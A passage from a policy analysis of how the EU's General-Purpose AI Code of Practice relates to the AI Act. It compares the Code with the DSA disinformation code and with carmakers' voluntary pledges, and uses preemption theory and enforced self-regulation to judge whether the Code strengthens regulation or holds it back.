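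The case is not over. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

### What platforms dropped when the code gained legal weight

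In October 2024, the remaining signatories asked for the code to be recognised under the DSA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025, and recognition took effect on 1 July. Full adherence to the code "may be considered" an appropriate way for a large platform to reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Independent auditors now check every year whether these platforms keep the commitments they accepted.

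Before this happened, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compared these with their 2022 lists. It covered 11 services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok and counted a measure once for each service that accepted it.

| Subject | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
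| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Placement of advertisements | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency website | 154 | 139 | −10% |
| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The total understates the decline in commitments because it includes three subjects (monitoring, the website and the task force) that concern the running of the code itself. Without them, commitments fell by 44%, from 490 to 273.

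The fall in political advertising commitments is less serious than it looks. Google's advertising service and TikTok account for 48 of the 58 withdrawals, and both argued that the measures no longer applied to them because they did not allow political advertisements. Democracy Reporting International replies in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that a ban also needs enforcement, and that the companies should report on that enforcement. This is a fair point, since the organisation had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during Romanian elections.

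The withdrawals from fact-checking are harder to defend. Google and Microsoft abandoned every fact-checking measure. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, called the measures disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk. Meta kept most of its measures but reserved the right to reconsider, and TikTok made its remaining promises conditional on similar services doing the same.

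All the platforms also withdrew from a commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted data. Under the DSA, national regulators vet these researchers, so the law may have made this commitment less useful.

Democracy Reporting International thinks the code's new legal weight led platforms to reconsider their commitments, and LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures. WhatsApp and Messenger, which were in principle outside the DSA's scope, gave up only three measures each. That fits the explanation, but both belong to Meta, which made smaller cuts than its competitors anyway. Politics may also have contributed to the cuts. The new lists came out in January 2025, the month when Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and Donald Trump returned to office.

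Some of the cuts may have changed little in practice. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a report by a network of European fact-checkers, found that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. A company risks little by ignoring a promise nobody checks, but an annual audit raises that risk. The new lists of commitments may therefore be weaker than the old ones but reflect more accurately what the platforms do.

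In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the code was recognised, covering the second half of 2025 (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). Recognition has not yet solved the older problems with fact-checking. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) found that promises of transparency remained largely unfulfilled and that fact-checkers were shut out of the code's governance.

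### How the AI Code differs

The AI Act was already law when work on the General-Purpose AI Code began, so AI companies could not use the Code to argue for delaying legislation, as the carmakers had done with their agreement. A provider that leaves the Code must still comply with the Act, whereas a carmaker that ignored the 1998 target broke no law, and neither did a platform that left the disinformation code in its early years. The disinformation code has been more like the AI Code since August 2023. X, for example, still had to obey the DSA after leaving it.

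The two codes also create a similar incentive to sign. According to Democracy Reporting International, a large platform that rejects part of the code has to show under the DSA that its own measures work at least as well. This requirement closely resembles the AI Act's route of alternative adequate means, but it did not stop Google and Microsoft from withdrawing from fact-checking. Having to justify other measures may be too weak an incentive to keep AI companies in the Code if they come to dislike it. They will have a clear opportunity to reconsider when the Commission revises the text and invites them to sign again.

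AI companies have less freedom than platforms to choose among the measures. A platform could drop fact-checking and remain a signatory, but an AI company that wants to drop outside evaluation would have to leave the whole Safety and Security chapter, which would be much more visible. An AI company can still lower its standards by changing its criteria for acceptable risk, which it sets itself, and outsiders may not notice.

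The carmakers' failure was easy to see because everyone measured it in grams per kilometre with the same test. The first disinformation code had no comparable measure, and the drafters of the AI Code dropped the performance indicators that might have provided one. If signatories' safety work is inadequate, the evidence will probably be spread across confidential reports that use different methods. That would make it harder for the Commission to justify stricter rules, including common rules, if it still has the power to write them.

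The lesson from the carmakers' unpunished failure applies only partly to AI providers. The carmakers had made a collective promise with no penalty for breaking it, while each AI provider is responsible for its own models and risks a fine. But the Commission took more than two years to fine X after it could begin enforcing the DSA against the company. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, so at that pace it would first fine a provider in late 2028. The provider could then challenge the fine in court, perhaps with the US government's support.

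## How could a code inside a law still hold back regulation?

The Code could lower what the AI Act requires in practice or weaken the case for later laws, even though it could not stop the Act itself, which was already law. Scholars developed the theory of preemption mainly for voluntary measures that companies take before any law exists, so it needs some adjustment to fit the Code.

### The theory of preemption

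*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares political action to a new competitor entering a market. Consumers who want stricter rules have to organise and lobby, which takes time and money. A company usually deters competitors by making entry less rewarding, but it can deter consumers from lobbying by making them better off, because people who already have most of what they want may not pay for a campaign to get the rest. The economists tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less.

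An invented example shows how voluntary action can deter campaigning for a law. Suppose that campaigning costs the public 10 and always succeeds. The law is worth 30 to the public if industry does nothing voluntarily. If industry already does a share x of what the law would require, the law adds only 30(1 − x). The public no longer gains from campaigning once that value falls to 10, which happens when x reaches two thirds.

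| Share industry already does | What the law would add | Gain from campaigning, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 |
| Half | 15 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 10 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 6 | −4 |

If companies voluntarily do two thirds of what a law would require, they avoid the last third of the burden, and the public gets benefits worth 20 without a campaign. A law would bring benefits worth 30, but campaigning for it would cost the public 10, leaving it with the same 20. Preempting the law therefore does the public no harm in this example, as long as companies keep doing their two thirds.

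Companies may slip back to half their earlier level after the campaign ends, which would leave the public with 15. A second campaign would add another 15, so it is worth starting only if it costs less than that. People would also have to notice the decline, which is hard when the companies do their own reporting.

How much companies do depends on how seriously they take the threat. If a campaign succeeds only half the time, the expected value of campaigning falls to 15(1 − x), and companies can deter a campaign by doing one third of what the law would require.

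Political scientists call the possibility of government intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, by Heritier and Sandra Eckert, found that the threat of legislation makes European companies willing to regulate themselves. Once companies have preempted legislation, their environmental self-regulation continues under only weak control. The two industries studied performed differently because their market incentives differed. The European carmakers' broken promise on emissions fits this account fairly well.

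Threatening stricter rules can also backfire. In European intermodal transport, which combines road, rail and water, the Commission threatened to tighten the rules if self-regulation failed. The threat led self-regulation to fail, and the existing rules ended up looser.

A weak voluntary scheme may also result from political opposition to a law, rather than being the reason the law is missing. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use such schemes because opponents have made environmental taxes impossible. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, so political opposition may also explain some of the Code's weaknesses. Without a code, the EU might have had vaguer duties and no better rules.

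### Enforced self-regulation

A government can combine voluntary action and law, which preemption theory treats as substitutes. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the law compel each company to write rules suited to its own business. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before a public agency approved them or sent them back as too lenient. The company would then pay for its own independent inspectors, and the agency would audit their work.

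Braithwaite argued mainly that governments can never afford enough inspectors. An American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the public regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association in 1969. The parent company of one Australian drug factory sent three inspectors there for more than a week twice a year, while the government sent one inspector for one day.

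The Code resembles this proposal because each signatory to the safety chapter writes its own Safety and Security Framework. But the Code lacks several controls that Braithwaite thought necessary.

| | Braithwaite's proposal | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write rules | Every company the law covers | Companies that sign |
| Approval | The agency can reject lenient rules | The AI Office receives the Framework but does not have to approve it |
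| If managers overrule the company's own inspectors | The compliance director must tell the agency or face prosecution | No equivalent duty |
| If the company breaks its own rules | The breach is punishable by law | Only a breach of the Act is punishable |

Braithwaite also wanted legislators to set minimum standards that no company could negotiate away, such as a national limit on dust in coal mines. The Code has no such limit on acceptable risk.

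Even with these controls, Braithwaite expected companies to write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and he admitted that there was no satisfactory answer to this objection. His partial defence was that companies also find loopholes in government rules, especially complicated ones. Ayres and Braithwaite revised and expanded the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, the original article was important because it recognised the contribution of business but kept a central role for the state in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

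### What changes when the law already exists

The AI Act's duties bind every provider, so nobody has to campaign for them. But the Act leaves open how officials and courts will interpret words such as "adequate", how firmly the Commission will enforce the duties, and whether legislators will pass further laws.

The invented example can be changed so that campaigners seek a strict interpretation of the existing law instead of a new law. They would have to lodge complaints, pay for technical studies and perhaps go to court, at a total cost of 10. If the Code already delivers two thirds of what the strict interpretation would require, they may decide the rest is not worth the effort. The last third would then be a legal duty that nobody insists on. Unlike in ordinary preemption, the Commission could insist on it at any time, without waiting for a campaign or a new law.

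### Does the Code become a ceiling?

The Code might become the most that anyone expects of providers under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that industry self-regulation is central to the Act's design and operation, and that the Code gives providers considerable discretion. Soder and Prović view the Code much more favourably, but they too think it reveals how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. If a company has carried out every measure in the Code, officials may see little reason to ask whether the Act requires more.

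Misunderstandings could make this worse. Some people wrongly believe that the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during the drafting, makes this mistake in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). If companies, their customers and national officials all make the same mistake, few people will challenge a signatory.

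The Code's "state of the art" standard for testing gives some protection against this, because its requirements should rise as methods improve, even if nobody amends the text.

The best test would be whether the Commission asks a signatory that follows the Code to do more than it specifies. No public case has tested this yet. Suppose that by 2028 most leading developers run human uplift trials on dangerous tasks, which the Code does not require. If the Commission told Alder, the invented signatory, that its tests had fallen behind without such trials, the Code would clearly not limit what the Commission can ask for. If the Commission dropped the matter because Alder had completed every measure in the Code, the critics would be right that the Code holds back regulation.

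### Would the Commission have written its own rules?

Preemption theory fits best with the Commission's fallback power to write common rules if the Code failed. That threat gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting, because the Commission's rules might have been more burdensome. Most of the threat disappeared once the Commission and the AI Board accepted the Code, which removed some of the pressure on companies to keep their promises.

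But the Commission might not have used the power, or used it well. Representatives of the member states would have had to vote on the rules, and the three largest states had asked for self-regulation in 2023. The Commission would also have started writing around the time the duties began to apply, so companies might have spent months without detailed guidance. The independent experts who wrote the Code could adopt measures that many participants disliked, while a committee of governments might have produced something weaker.

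If the Commission prepared draft rules in 2025 as a precaution, publishing them would let everyone compare them with the Code. Otherwise, the first real evidence will probably come from the review of the Code, due by mid-2027. If the review found serious failures and the Commission still refused to consider common rules, it would be hard to argue that the threat of such rules still existed.

### Does supervision turn into checking promises?

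The European Commission has promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. This creates a risk that the AI Office will check whether a company followed its own Framework without assessing whether the Framework was good enough.

Companies in other industries have joined voluntary programmes partly to avoid scrutiny. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily, including to face fewer inspections and enforcement actions, avoid future liability, prevent boycotts and encourage stricter standards that raise competitors' costs. The Code offers a comparable reward. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the Commission's guidelines let the AI Office consider a company's adherence to the Code when monitoring it, and take the company's commitments into account "favourably" when setting a fine.

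*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that self-assessment undermines the Act's accountability mechanisms. The worry is reasonable because the Code relies heavily on companies' own tests and criteria.

Braithwaite would probably reply that checking promises is an efficient use of a small staff, because a regulator that can rely on internal inspectors at responsible companies has more time for the others. This works only if the regulator can tell which companies are responsible, so it still needs to inspect some of them itself. The Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their safety incidents even though both signed the code, which is some evidence that it looks beyond paperwork.

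The AI Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources". The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds that this does not affect the budgetary procedure, so the requirement does not guarantee any particular sum. Its recitals call for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise.

We would learn the most if the Office evaluated a signatory's model itself and acted on a bad result, even though the company's documents were complete. It would also help to know whether the Office evaluates Meta's models more often than similar models from signatories. If it does, companies may be receiving less scrutiny in return for signing.

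### Is the Code an argument against further laws?

Companies or governments could oppose a new law by claiming that the Code already solves the problem. So far, little public evidence supports this worry.

In July 2025, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, according to AI Frontiers. The final Code came out just afterwards, so they were not offering it as a substitute for those obligations. Meta later cited the campaign when it refused to sign the Code. Businesses were lobbying against both the law and the Code. Andrews reports that the Commission ruled out a delay "at this time".

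Four months later, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept enforcement against model providers on schedule. The Council of the European Union's text attributes the delay to late standards, missing guidance and member states' slowness in setting up authorities. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules, which lacked finished technical detail, but not the rules for model providers, which had the Code.

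This is nearly the opposite of what preemption theory would predict. By supplying the missing detail, the Code may have removed the best excuse for a delay. But the two sets of rules also differ in other ways: the duties for models had applied since August 2025, they covered far fewer companies, and the Commission could enforce them without waiting for national authorities. Any of these differences could explain why the legislators did not change the date.

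The politics of the Omnibus also show that the EU was still willing to make new rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the Parliament's work on it. On 16 June 2026, the Parliament adopted the compromise and adopted none of the fourteen other amendments, which two right-wing groups had tabled. The compromise postponed some duties but added others. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Commission, these bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

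The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies whose AI systems it supervises. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. These powers cover AI systems rather than models, but many of the companies also provide models.

The legislators' decision to end the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act comes closer to supporting the critics. But their reason was that codes have little legal effect, not that a code makes regulation unnecessary.

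*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* asks whether a regime that postpones its key obligations can correct itself. This is a fair question about the high-risk rules, but it is weak evidence against the Code, which does not cover them.

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive is also weak evidence for the critics' case. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Code was still a draft then, and the Commission did not give it as a reason.

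Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed withdrawing it, and some members are still seeking liability rules. Even if the Code works well and reduces the chance of an accident, it gives victims no right to compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, fills part of this gap. It mainly helps individuals with injuries, damaged property or lost data, so a company would usually need another legal basis to claim damages if an AI model broke into its network.

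The liability debate will be a good test of whether the Code holds back further law. If governments or the Commission reject a new proposal by arguing that providers already follow the Code, critics will have a documented example of this effect. If opponents instead cite costs, competitiveness or the revised directive, the Code is probably not the obstacle.

The Commission has so far asked for more rules, at least internationally. According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 Financial Times report, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach were likely to recur. The Commission would have had less reason to seek a global agreement if it thought the Code was sufficient.

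### How a code can strengthen a law

The case for the Code begins with the Act's vague wording, which lets a company accused of a breach plausibly claim that it understood the words differently. The Code sets out in advance what the Commission expects of providers. A signatory that promised to report a death within ten days but took three weeks would struggle to argue that it had acted without delay, and would find it harder to deny negligence.

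A company's own Framework could be even more useful as evidence. Braithwaite thought that simple rules for one company might be easier to enforce than complicated rules for everyone, since complexity often makes convictions impossible. If Alder promised to protect its model against a certain kind of attacker and then did not, it could hardly argue that the standard didn't suit its business. The Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act, but it would start with a standard that Alder had called appropriate.

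The Code also goes beyond what many companies were doing. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos points to its call for scenarios of harm and estimates of their likelihood and severity. Many companies had only compared a model's test scores with a capability threshold, which measures what the model can do but not the risk. Papadatos also welcomes the requirement to define risk tiers in advance, because a company that waits until close to launch will be tempted to choose convenient ones.

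Soder and Prović add that the Code could produce the first detailed record of how leading developers manage risk. The AI Office could learn from incident reports which safeguards failed, and from successive Model Reports which risk estimates had been accurate. It could then use this evidence when the Commission revises the Code. Legislators could also use the evidence when writing later laws, if the Office published enough of it.

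A revision could, for example, replace some of the companies' own criteria with common limits. Papadatos cites American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Papadatos acknowledges that nobody can yet set equally precise limits for every AI risk, so the first version of the Code may have had to leave them out.

Tightening a voluntary code is risky because companies can leave. Braithwaite cites a model by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser in which a stricter standard improves the companies that comply but drives others to ignore it. In that model, tightening the standard past a certain point makes the overall result worse.

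The same could happen to the Code. Suppose ten signatories each do six units of safety work, for a total of 60. A revised Code raises the commitment to eight units each. Six companies accept, but four leave and cut back to three units each. The total is still 60, despite the stricter text.

The law can change that result. If the Commission made the four companies do five units each under the Act, the total would rise to 68. The Commission would therefore have more freedom to make the Code stricter if it firmly enforced the Act against companies outside the Code. If it left those companies alone, the drafters would have to keep the Code mild enough to keep signatories from leaving.

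### Has the Code influenced laws elsewhere?

Papadatos predicted in July 2025 that the Code would provide a "blueprint" for AI safety regulation worldwide. Companies might apply it everywhere to avoid separate procedures for each market, and legislators often borrow from existing rules. Soder and Prović expected a more modest effect. They thought the Code was designed more to give legal weight to ideas that already had international support than to export European rules. The main exception was copyright, where the Code follows existing EU law.

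The US evidence fits the modest prediction better. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must also report serious incidents, in their case to the AI Office. But New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before the final Code came out. Scott Wiener, the senator who sponsored SB 53, expanded it into a broad transparency bill on 9 July 2025, one day before the Code was published. He said the changes were based on recommendations from an expert group convened by California's governor.

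The legislators could have used the Code's drafts, which had been public since November 2024. But the requirements could also be similar because all three texts drew on policies that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, or on the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. California's influence on New York is clearer, because New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

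The resemblance between SB 53 and OpenAI's definition of systemic risk suggests that some influence has gone from California to Europe. Companies that combine their procedures for different laws may therefore bring American definitions to the EU as easily as European ones to California. Better evidence of the Code's influence would be a bill, committee report or sponsor's statement from outside the EU that cites the Code as the source of a particular rule.
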